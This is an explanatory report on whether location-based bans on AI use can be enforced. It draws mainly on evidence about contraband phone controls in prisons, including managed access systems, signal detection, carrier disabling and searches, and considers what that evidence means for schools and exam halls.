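# How well location-based bans on AI tools hold up, on the evidence of prisons, schools and exam halls

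## What a location-based ban on AI has to stop

A location-based ban on artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule against using AI in a defined physical place, together with the controls that enforce it there. The same use remains legal outside. A teacher who forbids chatbots in the classroom but allows them for homework imposes such a ban, as does an exam board that bars candidates from carrying phones, smart watches or earpieces into the hall. In prisons, the ban usually relies on an older ban on prisoners having phones, which are their most likely way to reach a chatbot. Because a location-based ban covers only use in that place, a student who works out an essay with a chatbot at home, memorises it and writes it down in class has not broken the rule.

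Hardly anyone has measured how well location-based bans work against AI, but far more evidence exists on phones. Prisons have tried for two decades to stop phone use, and schools and exam boards have imposed lighter controls. The phone evidence applies to AI only to the extent that using a chatbot depends on the same things as using a phone.

### Device, connection, service

To get an answer from a chatbot, a person in the room needs a charged, usable device, a cellular or Wi-Fi connection, and a service that responds, which in practice means an AI company's servers have to accept the question and run the model. If any of these is missing, the person can't use the chatbot. The exception is an on-device model, which runs on the phone or laptop itself and needs only the device.

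Each control attacks one link and leaves the others alone.

| Link | Controls that attack it | What the control leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Searches and scanners; lockable pouches, which keep a student's phone sealed until staff open them; detection systems, which locate a phone from its radio signals so that staff can take it | Every device that staff miss |
| Connection | Managed access systems, private cellular networks that capture the phones in a prison and let only approved ones through; jamming, which drowns the signal in radio noise; device disabling, in which a mobile carrier shuts off a phone that the prison has identified | The phone itself, and any network that the control does not cover |
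| Service | Service-side blocks, which the AI provider or the network operator applies | The device, the connection and every other service |

Mississippi's prison system could not completely stop phones from getting in, so it tried to make them useless once they were inside. Sean Smith, then head of the state's Corrections Investigation Division, told Route Fifty (2013) that staff and visitors smuggled phones in and that others came over the fence. In 2010 the state installed a managed access system at its penitentiary at Parchman, shifting its effort from the phones themselves to their connections.

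Prisoners evidently did not throw away the phones caught by that system. *A Case Study of Mississippi State Penitentiary's Managed Access Technology* (Grommon, Carter and colleagues, 2015) analysed five months of the system's records and found that 85 percent of these phones tried to connect more than once. The company behind the system had expected them to become worthless. In Urgent Communications' *Mississippi showcases deployment to halt prison cell-phone use*, its chief operating officer said that a contraband phone (one that a prisoner holds without permission) "basically becomes a paperweight". But a phone without service still records sound and video, and a managed access system cannot stop a phone from using Wi-Fi, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Managed access systems can prevent contraband cellphone use*.

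A ban can also be enforced without blocking any link, by making people want the forbidden thing less. *Contraband and Interdiction Modalities Used in Correctional Facilities* (Peterson, Kim and Shukla, 2024) lists this as one of three broad approaches in prisons, along with preventing entry and finding what has already entered. Its example is drug treatment. For phones, the equivalent might be cheaper and more private calls on the official lines, since Grommon and colleagues name the cost and monitoring of those lines as plausible reasons why prisoners want their own phones.

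### Why prisons are the main test

Prison authorities have powers that no school or exam board will ever have. They own the building, decide who enters and may search anyone at any hour. Shukla, Peterson and Kim (2024), in *The Scope, Severity, and Interdiction of Contraband Cell Phones in Correctional Facilities*, surveyed American state prison systems about their practice in 2020. All 20 systems that gave usable answers used metal detectors, pat searches, strip searches and cell searches, and they still recovered 25,840 phones that year. Punishments can also be severe. Mississippi made possessing a phone in prison a felony with a sentence of three to fifteen years. The state's Supreme Court upheld a twelve-year term for a man whose phone jail staff had failed to take when they booked him in. Prison Legal News describes the case in *The Fight Over Cellphones in Prisons Rages On*.

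Prisoners have strong reasons to get round those powers and very little else to do. Smith said they have "24 hours a day, 365 days a year" to work out how to beat the staff. Much of what they want is ordinary. At Parchman the system logged an average of 4,678 attempts a day in the spring and summer of 2012, and 6,110 on Mother's Day. Prisoners can also wait, and someone who tries every day can benefit from a gap in coverage that lasts only one afternoon. The seven busiest phones in those records stayed active for 96 days on average, and probably longer, because several were already in use when the records began or still in use when they ended.

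The pressure varies even among prisons. Heads of security in England and Wales described phones as a feature of life throughout the system except in women's and juvenile prisons, according to Russell Webster's summary of a Ministry of Justice study.

Schools have less power than prisons to enforce a ban, but most students also have less motivation to evade one. Hundreds of students arrive each morning with phones that they own legally and may need for the journey home. Teachers cannot strip-search them, and the worst penalty is mild. However, a chatbot might save a student only ten minutes on a worksheet, and the ban ends in the afternoon, when students get their phones back. A control that would barely slow a prisoner down could plausibly stop most of this use by making it inconvenient.

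An exam ban lasts only a few hours, the invigilators know every candidate by name and seat, and nobody has months to test it for weaknesses. But a candidate can spend weeks preparing a hidden device that needs to work only once, and a handful of answers may decide a grade or a university place. One successful cheat in a hall of two hundred is therefore a serious failure, unlike one student glancing at a chatbot in a school of a thousand.

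So prison results do not transfer directly to other settings. A control that fails in a prison may still work against bored fifteen-year-olds. Success in a prison may have depended on powers that a head teacher lacks, such as officers' power to search cells at night and prosecutors' power to threaten years of extra custody. But prisons have the longest record and the users who are hardest to stop, so a weakness in a technology will probably show up there first.

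### What gets through, and who else it affects

The measure that matters most is the circumvention rate: the share of attempted or wanted use that still happens despite the control. Let S stand for the uses that succeed, B for the attempts that the control blocks, and D for the uses that people wanted but gave up on because of the control. Then

circumvention rate = S / (S + B + D).

Leaving out D gives the failure rate among attempts alone, which can be much higher than the rate among everyone who wanted to use the tool. Suppose 100 students want to use a chatbot in class, 90 decide it is not worth the trouble, and 8 of the remaining 10 succeed. The control fails against 80 percent of attempts but only 8 percent of wanted use. A school would care mainly about the second figure. An exam board has reason to care about the first as well, since it shows how well the control works against candidates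 determined to cheat.

A control can also score well and still be a bad idea because of its collateral effect, meaning the harm or disruption to people or communications it was not aimed at. One reason Smith gave for not jamming phones at Parchman was "I'm inside the unit, and sometimes I need to make a call." Managed access systems can block legitimate calls near the prison, and their operators have to arrange for emergency calls to go through. Jamming could also disrupt communications outside the prison. The Associated Press' *FCC gives state prisons the go-ahead to jam signals from contraband cellphones* (2026) reported that the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US radio and telephone services, voted on November 19, 2026 to let state prisons jam contraband phones. Prisons that do so must first test for harmful interference and notify nearby communities, according to *FCC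 Approves Cellphone Jamming in State and Local Prisons* (Bosch, 2026). In a school, a control on phones might affect a student who reads a glucose sensor through one.

### Counting use that nobody sees

The circumvention rate is hard to measure because S, successful use, is what the authority did not catch. Officials publish what they can count, and the usual counts are poor substitutes for S.

Seizures are the most common measure. Imagine a prison with 1,000 cells, 100 of which hold a hidden phone at any moment, because smugglers replace every phone that officers take. Officers find three in ten of the phones in the cells they search. In the first year they carry out 1,000 searches, spread evenly over the cells, and find 30 phones. In the second year they carry out 2,000 and find 60. The prison still holds 100 phones, but a newspaper could report that the phone problem had doubled, and the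 governor could reply that enforcement had become twice as effective.

His Majesty's Prison and Probation Service, which runs the prisons of England and Wales, counted 15,375 phones in the year to March (HMPPS, 2026). It likewise warns that an increase may mean that staff found more items, rather than that more were present. Confusing the two can even make controls look harmful. When Peterson and colleagues compared 282 American prisons, those that used more kinds of control recovered more phones, roughly 29 percent more for each additional kind when their regression coefficient is converted to a percentage. They do not conclude that controls attract phones. Recoveries depend on both how much contraband exists and how hard staff look for it, and prisons with a bad problem tend to buy more equipment.

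A fall in contraband finds is no easier to interpret. Clement, Kieckhaefer and Marshall (2021), in *Contraband Interdiction Pilot Program (CIPP), Full Evaluation Report*, evaluated a Californian prison that began to screen every person and package at the entrance. Staff found contraband on visitors nine times before the programme and once afterwards. The screening may have deterred visitors from bringing contraband, but the state also suspended visits during the study because of the pandemic, so fewer people could have brought it in.

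Blocked connection attempts are easier to count than hidden phones, because a machine logs them and nobody has to search a cell. The vendor at Parchman announced 216,320 blocked attempts in the first 29 days. But Grommon and colleagues show that such a total is a poor guide to how many people are trying to use phones. The system they studied recorded 706,387 attempts from 3,654 devices between March and July 2012. Half of the devices made 11 attempts or fewer, while 153, about 4 percent, produced 66 percent of the total. Blocking itself inflates the count, because callers who can't get through may redial. Some attempts may not have involved a caller, since 280,911 went to a code that requests a data connection, which a phone may send automatically when it looks for service. The system also blocked any phone that was not on its approved list, so some of the devices may not have belonged to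 prisoners.

The larger gap in the log is the calls and texts the system missed, which Grommon and colleagues state nobody can count. The system detected 706,387 attempts in those five months. If that was 95 percent of all attempts, about 37,000 got through. If it was 40 percent, a figure they use as a hypothetical, more than a million did. Trends in the log are also unreliable, because the share of attempts the system catches can change. Detected attempts fell by 79 percent between August 2010 and June 2011, probably because AT&T's new 3G service reduced what the system could catch, rather than because prisoners were giving up.

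Seizures at Parchman missed many devices. The system there detected 2,260 different devices in March and April 2012, while officers confiscated 257 phones in the four months from January to April.

Surveys could in principle measure use that no control detects, but they depend on people admitting to something punishable. The Ministry of Justice study that Webster summarised, *The demand for and use of illicit phones in prison*, drew on interviews with 67 prisoners and 20 heads of security in 20 prisons, and it cautions that its findings may not be representative. Surveys can instead ask about availability, which people can discuss without confessing to anything. In HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Annual Report 2025-26*, 41 percent of men and 38 percent of women said that drugs were easy to get in their jail, though these figures do not show how many of them use drugs.

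Drug testing also shows what a sound measure would look like. Each month, prisons in England and Wales are supposed to test a random 5 percent of their prisoners, or 10 percent in small prisons. Because the prisoners are chosen at random, the share who test positive estimates how common drug use is, regardless of how hard staff are searching. In 2017–18 it was about 21 percent. Even this method fails easily. HMPPS considers the figures for the next two years too low because the test could not identify two new drugs that were circulating. In the year to March 2026, too few prisons did enough testing for any national estimate. No such test exists for phones or chatbots, because using them leaves nothing that a urine test could detect.

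There are therefore three questions to ask about every control: how much use gets through, who else the control affects, and whether the result carries over to AI. The amount that gets through should be compared with the amount people wanted, with an allowance for use nobody detected. Whether the result carries over to AI depends on the link the control targets. Evidence that a managed access system stops calls from a prison wing applies reasonably well to a chatbot on a distant server, which a phone reaches over the same network. It does not apply to a model already stored on the phone.

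## Keeping phones out of prisons and disabling those that get in

Keeping phones out of a prison works against every form of AI, including models that run on the phone itself. But none of the 20 state prison systems that Shukla and colleagues surveyed kept phones out completely in 2020, and even the one with the fewest finds recovered 14. American prisons also search for phones that get in, and since 2021 federal rules have let them make mobile carriers shut those phones off.

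### Over the fence and through the gate

Smugglers fly phones in by drone or hide them in hollowed-out footballs, and corrupt employees bring others in, according to *FCC expected to allow state prisons to jam contraband cellphone signals* (Kinnard, 2026). Netting along the perimeter can stop a football but does less against a drone, which can fly over the net and drop its load in the yard. The Federal Communications Commission's notice *Promoting Technological Solutions to Combat Contraband Wireless Device Use in Correctional Facilities* (2025) describes drones as a growing route and cites research showing that newer models carry heavier loads for less money.

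Officials say prisoners pay up to $8,000 for one phone (WSOC-TV, *FCC voting on phone jamming to crack down on crimes*, 2026). At that price a smuggler can probably afford to lose several packages for each one that arrives, and seizures may push the price higher by making phones scarcer. Smuggling also endangers officers who interrupt it. In 2010 an attacker shot Robert Johnson, a captain who worked against contraband in South Carolina, six times at home. Prisoners had ordered the attack on a contraband phone after Johnson's team seized a package (Route Fifty, *Feds vote to move forward with cellphone jamming*, 2025).

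Officers who find a phone in a cell often can't tell how it got there, so much of the evidence on smuggling routes is what prison officials believe. Shukla and colleagues, working with the Urban Institute, surveyed all 50 state prison systems in March 2021 about the previous year. Thirty-one replied, and 20 of those, holding over 55 percent of state prisoners, gave answers complete enough to analyse. About 35 percent of the 20 called phones thrown over the fence a serious problem, and 25 percent said the same of phones brought in by staff. Most put visitors, contractors and volunteers among the least serious routes. However, prisons had paused visits in 2020 because of the pandemic, so visitors may matter more in an ordinary year.

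The same systems searched prisoners more thoroughly than they searched their own officers. These are the shares of the 20 that used each control on each group:

| Control | Prisoners | Security staff | Visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular pat search | 100% | 65% | 70% |
| Walk-through metal detector | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Dogs | 75% | 60% | 65% |
| Whole-body scanner | 45% | 35% | 30% |
| Scanner chair, which detects metal hidden inside the body | 55% | 10% | 10% |

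Nearly all the systems sent officers through a metal detector, but only 13 regularly pat-searched them and only two put them in the scanner chair. An officer enters the prison several times a week, so weak checks leave many chances to bring in a phone. Tighter searches might stop this, but they might also drive officers away, and 60 percent of the systems named recruiting and keeping staff as their most important problem.

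Scanners can also pose health risks. Metal detectors can interfere with pacemakers, and the radiation from body scanners may harm pregnant women. Prisons may also avoid repeatedly scanning prisoners who go out to work and come back, because the radiation doses add up. Those prisoners could also bring in phones, although more than half of the prison systems considered this a minor problem or no problem.

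Staff dismissals are as hard to interpret as phone seizures. Fifteen prison systems dismissed about 450 security staff for smuggling phones in 2020, 403 of them in one state. That state may have had more corruption among its officers than the others, or it may have investigated more thoroughly.

### What the seizure counts leave out

Two states account for over half of the survey's 25,840 recovered phones, one with 7,971 and the other with more than 6,000. Half of the systems found 180 phones or fewer. According to Kinnard, the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said in November 2026 that the country's state and local prisons confiscate 25,000 phones a year. The FCC had cited the survey's similar total in its notice, but that total covers only 20 states in 2020. If Carr was relying on it, the national total is probably higher.

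Phone counts are easier to compare when adjusted for the number of prisoners. An earlier survey of 301 prisons in six states, cited by Shukla and colleagues, found an average of 31 phones per 1,000 prisoners in 2018. The highest count for any single prison was 366. South Carolina confiscated 4,107 phones and accessories in 2015, when it held more than 20,000 people, according to a statement the FCC published. That is roughly 200 items per 1,000 prisoners, though the total includes accessories such as chargers. California recovered 6,776 phones in 2022.

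Prison authorities know little about which of their controls led to these finds. Fifteen of the 20 systems wanted help identifying promising practices, and 14 wanted help assessing whether their current methods worked.

Punishment probably deters less than one would expect from the statutes. All 50 states prohibit phones in prison, and a large majority impose criminal penalties. But the prison systems in the survey averaged 721 disciplinary reports to prisoners over phones in 2020, 36 prosecutions and 12 convictions. A few very active states raised those averages. The median system had one prosecution and no convictions, so a prisoner caught with a phone usually faced prison discipline rather than another sentence. Long terms like the twelve years that Mississippi's Supreme Court upheld seem to be rare.

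### Finding a phone by its signal

Officers can't search every cell every day, but they can detect a phone when it transmits. Sensors pick up the transmissions, and software estimates where they came from. The equipment can also collect the phone's international mobile equipment identity, a number that identifies the handset rather than the user's account. Officers can then search the area or use the number to have the phone shut off. In 2020, 40 percent of the prison systems that Shukla and colleagues surveyed had equipment of this kind, and 35 percent had handheld detectors.

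Some detection systems only receive signals, so they can identify a phone in use but not an idle one. More advanced systems transmit a signal that makes an idle phone identify itself. Because these systems use the mobile carriers' frequencies, a prison needs the carriers' agreement and the FCC's approval to run one.

Neither kind can find a phone switched off, because the phone sends no signal. The same would be true of a phone running an on-device model with its radios off. A prisoner who turns the phone on for a few minutes at a time also gives a listening system little signal to detect.

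Walls and distance weaken a phone's signal, so a prison with too few sensors will miss phones deep inside a building. More sensitive sensors may pick up phones in the car park or on a nearby road, and the system then has to determine whether each phone is inside the prison. A mistake matters little if an officer searches a cell needlessly, but much more if a carrier shuts off a neighbour's phone.

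### Having the carrier shut it off

Officers can disable a phone without searching for it, because they only need to show that it is somewhere inside the prison. To confiscate it, they need to know which cell it is in and then find where the prisoner has hidden it.

Carriers had long wanted a court order before they would shut off a customer's phone. In its 2021 order, which has the same title as the later notice, the FCC (2021) judged that court orders would be slower and more burdensome, and set up a procedure without a judge:

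1. The company behind a detection or managed access system applies to the FCC. It must show that the system is designed to locate only devices inside the prison, that its analysis can reliably separate contraband phones from others, and that it won't interfere with emergency calls.
2. Once the FCC approves the system, the company tests it at each prison that wants to use it for disabling and certifies the results.
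3. A designated official sends the carrier a request to disable phones that the system has identified. The official must work for the government and have responsibility for the prison, as a warden does. For a state prison, the state's attorney general must sign the letter that puts this person forward.
4. The carrier must disable the phone within two business days, without reviewing the request further.

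The carrier has to shut off the handset as well as the subscription, because otherwise the user could open a new account. Roebuck reported in *Listen* that a prisoner at South Carolina's Lee Correctional Institution called T-Mobile to get a dead phone working again, and the representative refused because the company had linked it to a contraband device.

Albert Fox Cahn, founder of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, told the news service Context that letting a prison official have a phone disconnected without oversight was "really ripe for abuse". The FCC relies mostly on technical safeguards. It reviews each system, and the company runs tests at each prison, to reduce the risk of flagging the wrong phone. System operators also have a reason to be careful because they lack the protection from state lawsuits that carriers get. But these safeguards do not fully meet Cahn's objection,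 since the carrier must act on a valid request without checking it.

Few prisons had completed the process by September 2025. The FCC had approved eight companies' systems, 16 officials in seven states and 38 site certifications, each for one system at one prison. In March 2021, before the disabling rules existed, 230 prisons in 27 states had approval to run managed access or detection systems. Most of those prisons could presumably have sought certification. States also need money for equipment. South Carolina's detection system cost $18.5 million, according to *South Carolina Sees Breakthrough in Fight Against Contraband Phones* (Casper, 2025).

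### South Carolina's results

South Carolina began disabling phones at Lee in late July 2023. Within about two months it had shut off 790, in a prison of 1,080 people, according to Corrections1, a news site for prison staff. That is nearly three phones for every four prisoners, and more than twice as many as any prison in the six-state survey recovered in all of 2018. Lee's problem may have been exceptional, but the number also suggests that ordinary searches can miss many phones. The records from Parchman suggested the same, since they showed far more devices than officers had confiscated.

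It is less clear how quickly prisoners replaced the phones. Context reported that Lee had disabled "more than 800" phones by late January 2024. If that figure was up to date, the prison had disabled very few more in the previous four months, perhaps because few new ones were arriving or because prisoners had learned to hide theirs from the system. But officials may have been quoting an old total.

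Statewide figures suggest that phones kept coming in. In 2024 South Carolina disabled about 2,600 phones at six prisons, according to Casper. Bryan Stirling, then director of the state's prisons, compared the work to Whac-A-Mole, because another phone came in each time the state shut one off. Some of the 2,600 may have been phones already inside when a prison first switched the system on, so the total doesn't measure how quickly phones were replaced.

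Even if prisoners replace every phone, disabling can reduce use by shortening the time each one works. When arrivals are steady,

phones working at any moment = new phones per month × months each one lasts.

The 2,600 phones come to about 36 per prison per month. If that many new phones arrived each month and each lasted a week before the carrier shut it off, a prison would have about eight working phones at any moment. If each lasted three months, about as long as the busiest phones at Parchman stayed active, it would have about 108. The number of working phones therefore depends on the time between a phone's first use and its shut-off, which South Carolina's totals do not include. That time includes the carrier's two business days and however long the prison takes to detect the phone and send the request.

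Disabling phones might curb AI use less than it curbs organised crime, unless the cost of replacing them deters both. Someone running a drug business needs customers and partners to be able to call back, and loses contacts each time a number goes dead. A chatbot user can ask their questions in one evening and carry on later from another phone.

The closest thing to a before-and-after measure is the number of calls on official lines. Calls on Lee's legal landlines rose by more than 50 percent, according to the Carolina News and Reporter, a student news service. Stirling later gave Context a figure of about 68 percent. He also described prisoners sliding phones out under their doors during a search to avoid being caught with them. The rise in calls is better evidence than the count of disabled phones because it reflects a change in prisoners' behaviour. Comparison figures from a similar prison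 that had not started disabling phones would strengthen it, since calls may have been rising for other reasons. It also gives no information about prisoners who kept a working phone and made no more official calls than before.

Two years into the programme, state officials still considered the problem serious. Joel Anderson, the acting head of the prison system, called the situation "highly dangerous" for staff, prisoners and the public in a July statement (South Carolina Attorney General, 2025). That September he said that the existing technology had "really helped us a lot, but it can be better", according to Casper. Both remarks came during a campaign for permission to jam phones, which the FCC granted unanimously in November 2026 (Neenan, 2026). Officials who wanted jamming had a reason to stress the failures of disabling, but they also had a reason to defend the millions they had spent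 on it.

### Whether cheaper calls would help

Prisoner advocates would rather reduce the demand for phones. Bianca Tylek, who runs the advocacy group Worth Rises, told Context that states "could just make phone calls free". She also rejected the idea that everyone with a contraband phone wants it for crime. If many prisoners mainly want to talk to their families, free calls would give them a lawful way to do so and leave smugglers with fewer customers.

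Stirling replied that official calls were already cheap. Prisoners in South Carolina could call from their cells on monitored tablets for 83 cents per 15 minutes, while getting a phone into the prison cost about $6,000. That sum would buy roughly 1,800 hours of official calls, or nearly five hours a day for a year, so nobody would pay it just to save on calls.

But Stirling's comparison covers only the person who buys the phone. Several prisoners may share one, and someone who borrows it for a few minutes might pay much less than $6,000. Even 83 cents may be a lot to a person with almost no income. Some people may also want privacy for reasons unrelated to crime.

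The rise in official calls at Lee supports part of each argument. It suggests that many people had been using contraband phones for conversations they were willing to have on a monitored line, as Tylek would expect. But unless the price of official calls fell at the same time, they had already been able to make those calls legally and had chosen not to. Losing the illegal phone seems to have mattered more to them than the price. Free calls might have drawn others away from contraband phones, but Lee did not test that.

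The pandemic came closer to testing the effect of cheaper calls. In 2020 prison administrators offered free or discounted calls, which should have reduced demand for contraband phones. But they also suspended visits, which may have increased demand by leaving prisoners with fewer ways to see their families. Fewer visitors and trips outside also meant fewer chances to bring phones in. Shukla and colleagues warn that all of these changes probably affected their counts, so the 2020 figures don't show the effect of cheaper calls alone.

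A better test would introduce in-cell telephones or free calls at some prisons before others, and count illicit phones at all of them with the same detection equipment. South Carolina's tablets show that lawful calling from a cell does not by itself end the trade in illicit phones. Free calls home would not meet a prisoner's demand for AI, but a monitored chatbot on the tablet might.

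## Managed access systems, which let only approved phones connect

A managed access system blocks calls and data on contraband phones without anyone having to find them. Phones inside the walls automatically join the prison's own network, which connects only approved phones, so a chatbot request from a smuggled phone would never reach the AI company's servers. This works only if the phone joins the prison's network rather than a commercial one, and most failures involve phones that don't.

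### One phone's route through the system

When a prisoner switches on a smuggled phone, the phone scans for its carrier's towers and connects to the one with the strongest signal, ordinarily a commercial tower outside the prison. The prison's antennas transmit on the same frequencies, follow the same protocols and broadcast the carrier's own network code, so the phone treats them as more of its carrier's towers. Grommon and colleagues explain that the system has to imitate every carrier in the area at once, since prisoners may have phones from any of them.

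When a phone tries to connect, it sends the system numbers that identify the handset and the subscription. The system checks these against its list of approved devices, connects listed phones such as officers' as usual, and refuses others. At Parchman, a refused caller heard a recorded warning that using an unauthorised phone there was a felony, while texts and data requests failed without a message. Incoming calls also failed, because a phone captured by the system no longer appears on its carrier's network.

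Prisons can choose less strict rules. In 2010 Verizon told the US Department of Commerce that a prison could let an unknown phone complete one call before blocking it, to avoid cutting off people nearby. That would also let every newly smuggled phone make one call.

Federal law prohibits technology that interferes with emergency calls, so a managed access system must connect them even from contraband phones. The system at Parchman sends these calls directly to the nearest emergency call centre. Other systems pass them to the carrier, which may not know that they came from a prison. Some carriers may therefore insist on direct routing. In tests at Parchman, an emergency call took about 7 seconds to connect through the system and 4.5 seconds without it. Grommon and colleagues considered this acceptable against an industry benchmark of 10 to 20 seconds.

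On 4G and 5G networks, the phone also checks that the network is genuine, using a secret key that only its SIM card and its home carrier hold. A prison antenna that imitates a tower cannot pass this check, so newer systems need more help from the carriers. The FCC's 2025 notice describes an evolved version of managed access in which the prison's network becomes a roaming partner of each carrier, like the foreign network that serves a traveller's phone abroad. Roaming works because the two networks cooperate to authenticate the phone, and the evolved system does not let contraband phones authenticate.

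The FCC considers the evolved systems easy to upgrade when carriers add new frequencies or technologies. That would fix one of the worst weaknesses of the older systems, but the detailed studies from Mississippi and California cannot confirm it because both examined systems that predate 5G.

### Where coverage fails

The prison's signal has to be stronger than every commercial signal inside the fence and weaker outside it. Prison buildings make this difficult because they tend to contain materials that block and reflect radio waves unpredictably, according to the National Institute of Justice. Where the prison's signal is too weak, a phone connects to a commercial tower and works normally.

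Where the signal extends past the prison fence, it also captures the phones of people who live or work nearby. The Parchman system blocked a number of legitimate calls when it first started. A farmer who tried to call from a tractor in a nearby field heard the felony warning, and staff had to add the number to the approved list. After about six months of adjustments, the system was intercepting roughly one call a month from outside the prison. Even then, the contractor drove a 36-mile route at least once a week to check the signal.

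Parchman also had the advantage of about 18,000 acres of mostly rural land, so one main antenna site on a water tower could serve most of the prison. Baltimore's jail complex is downtown, where a signal as strong as Parchman's would have captured the neighbours' phones, so officials used a network of small antennas spread through the buildings instead.

Operators have stronger legal reasons to keep their signal from spilling outside the prison than to fill dead spots inside it. They need a lease from a carrier to transmit on its frequencies, and the lease sets a boundary that the signal must not cross. No outside rule requires the signal to reach every cell. Grommon and colleagues advise prisons to require coverage tests in their contracts, because nobody has to run them otherwise. An engineer who is unsure how much power to use has good reason to choose too little, which leaves more places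 where a contraband phone will work.

Carriers can open gaps in these systems by changing their networks. AT&T did not warn Mississippi's prison department before it switched on the 3G service that probably caused the fall in detected attempts at Parchman. Officials took several months to realise that their system needed an upgrade to intercept 3G calls. The leases required carriers to give notice of such changes but included no way to enforce this.

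High winds also caused failures at Parchman by turning the antennas. A misaligned antenna keeps transmitting, so the fault is easy to miss. Drops in the power supply weakened the signal. Local news reported weather-related outages in August 2010 and March 2014, and prisoners sent out pictures from their phones during the second. Prisoners also attacked the equipment. Some cut exposed cables, and one on farm duty drove a tractor into an equipment enclosure. Staff then buried the cables and put up fences.

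Maintenance took much more work than the state had expected. "Our biggest misconception was the idea that it was plug-and-play," Sean Smith said in Route Fifty's *Managing cellular access means really managing it, sometimes daily* (2013). Staff had to update the approved list whenever employees joined or left. When Grommon and colleagues visited in May 2012, the system still had no effective way to detect its own faults. The phone contractor, Global Tel Link, had at first monitored it remotely and did not always tell the prison about outages.

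These gaps are more serious than their size suggests because prisoners can look for them. If a system captures nine phones in ten but misses one carrier's new service, smugglers can switch to that carrier. Grommon and colleagues suggest that some phones that kept trying to connect for months belonged to prisoners checking whether the system was down. A short outage may be of little use to someone who has to reach a particular person at a particular time, but a chatbot is always available, so a prisoner could save up questions and ask them all during the next outage.

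### What the evaluations measured

Grommon and colleagues studied Parchman because it was the first American prison with a working managed access system. They held a focus group with the people who ran it, including employees of the two companies involved. They also analysed monthly totals from August 2010 to July 2012, and more detailed records for the last five months, when the system intercepted 645,722 calls and 60,665 texts.

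The researchers concluded that the system worked, in that it could detect and block phones inside the prison. But they did not measure its vulnerabilities or how prisoners might manipulate it, and they did not carry out an engineering assessment of the site. The companies' employees mentioned rumours that prisoners got round the system with particular dialling methods and phone settings, which the researchers recommended investigating.

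The study also had no data from before the installation, so it could not compare phone use with and without the system. It relied instead on the impressions of officials, who believed that prisoners had become less willing to pay for phones, that they were making more calls on official lines, and that confiscations had fallen. However, the study reports 2,214 phones recovered at Parchman in 2008 and more than 3,400 in 2013. The second figure is surprisingly high for a prison that confiscated 257 phones in the first four months of 2012, so it may cover more than one prison. Either way, it doesn't support the claim that confiscations fell.

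*Managed Access Technology To Combat Contraband Cell Phones in Prison* (Grommon, 2018) is a later process evaluation, which examines how people run a programme rather than how well it achieves its aim. It drew on measures of the system's output and interviews with the people involved. Grommon found that managed access captured large volumes of contraband traffic but required careful planning, a lot of staff support and complicated partnerships with carriers. This agrees with the Parchman case study and can help a prison decide whether it could run such a system. But the circumvention rate can't be worked out from the amount of traffic captured.

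### What a count of blocked attempts can show

A log of blocked attempts shows that the system is running and that unapproved phones are trying to connect. It also identifies the busiest handsets, which a prison needs to know to have a carrier disable them. It can also show what people want phones for. The most-dialled numbers at Parchman included carriers' customer service lines, voicemail accounts, a chat line and a public library's recorded stories for children. Most texts went to private individuals. The records could not show which calls or texts concerned crime.

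The log is a much poorer guide to how many prisoners have phones. Officials believed that about a quarter of Parchman's prisoners, or roughly 840 people, had one. Yet the log lists 3,654 devices, more than the 3,354 prisoners held there that year. It may include phones that belonged to outsiders or were in the prison only briefly, and prisoners may have had several each.

Prisoners must register the numbers they want to call on the official lines, so staff could check whether a blocked call was going to one of those numbers, which would suggest that the phone belonged to a prisoner. Officials estimated that they could link about 90 percent of intercepted traffic to prisoners in this way. But nearly half of all the attempts went to a code that requests a data connection or to a carrier's customer service line, and neither is likely to be on a prisoner's list of contacts. The estimate is too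 high if officials matched each call separately, but it could be right if they matched a phone once and then attributed all its traffic to the same prisoner.

Daily totals are as hard to interpret as the monthly ones. The system recorded 8,832 attempts on April 9, 2012, but only 983 on July 24, when it may have been down for most of the day.

Confiscated phones could provide a better measure. Staff at Parchman compared the call records on these phones with the system's log to find out when it had failed, and the same comparison could give a rough capture rate. If a batch of confiscated phones held records of 1,000 attempted calls from inside the prison and the system had logged 900 of them, its capture rate for those phones would be 90 percent. The rate might not hold for all phones, since some prisoners delete their records and careful users are less likely to lose their phones, but it would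 at least account for calls the system missed. Officers could also carry test phones from each carrier through every building to find dead spots before prisoners do.

The Parchman log is also limited as evidence about AI. A chatbot needs a data connection, but the log counts requests for data connections as voice calls, a category that made up 91 percent of all attempts. So even a precise capture rate for calls in 2012 would be weak evidence of how well a system blocks chatbots on a modern phone.

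### California's unfinished system

California planned to install managed access in all 33 of its state prisons after promising results from a one-day test at one prison in early 2011. The test intercepted more than 4,000 attempts to call, text or go online. Use of the official phones rose by 64 percent in the following days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prisons seek ally in crackdown on cellphones*. That is close to the rise at Lee after South Carolina began disabling phones, and suggests blocking moves some calls onto official lines. But a one-day test can't show whether prisoners would have stayed on those lines once they had looked for ways around the system.

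Four state senators asked for an independent review of the plan. The California Council on Science and Technology's *The Efficacy of Managed Access Systems to Intercept Calls* (2012) concluded that the technology was not mature enough for large-scale installation. The council's team read the technical documents, questioned experts and suppliers, and visited prisons, but did no tests of its own.

The council objected partly because the state had not reliably measured how many contraband phones it had and had no method for judging whether a system worked. The equipment on sale, which suppliers had adapted from small cellular networks or phone-testing equipment, was also unproven in prisons, and the council found only two suppliers large enough to attempt the project. The only American prison known to have a system was Parchman, where it was still not fully operational in November 2011, more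 than a year after it was switched on.

The council also warned that a managed access system would fall behind the carriers, because it could not recognise phones using a new service such as LTE, the main 4G standard, until someone upgraded it. The state's terms gave the supplier a year to add each new technology, but did not make clear when the year began and set no penalty for missing the deadline.

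It recommended measuring phone use before any installation and then running one or more pilots for at least 12 months, overseen by an independent group. The pilots would compare the volume of phone use before the installation with that of blocked calls afterwards. A baseline would have been a great improvement on Parchman, but this comparison would not have shown how many calls still got through. If prisoners made 1,000 calls a day before the installation and the system then blocked 900, the other 100 might have got through, or prisoners might have given up on them. The pilots would also have needed a count of successful calls.

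The state signed a contract with Global Tel Link in April 2012, a few weeks before the review came out. The prison department maintained that the company would be able to keep up with new technology, according to San Quentin News' *CDCR losing battle in disrupting cell phones in prisons*. By 2015 the department had halted the expansion after 18 prisons because it feared that phones were outpacing the system, CBS News reported. Inverse's *4G networks are too fast for prisons* attributes the problem to 4G and LTE, which carry calls very differently from the networks carriers ran in 2011. The council had named the same technology in 2012.

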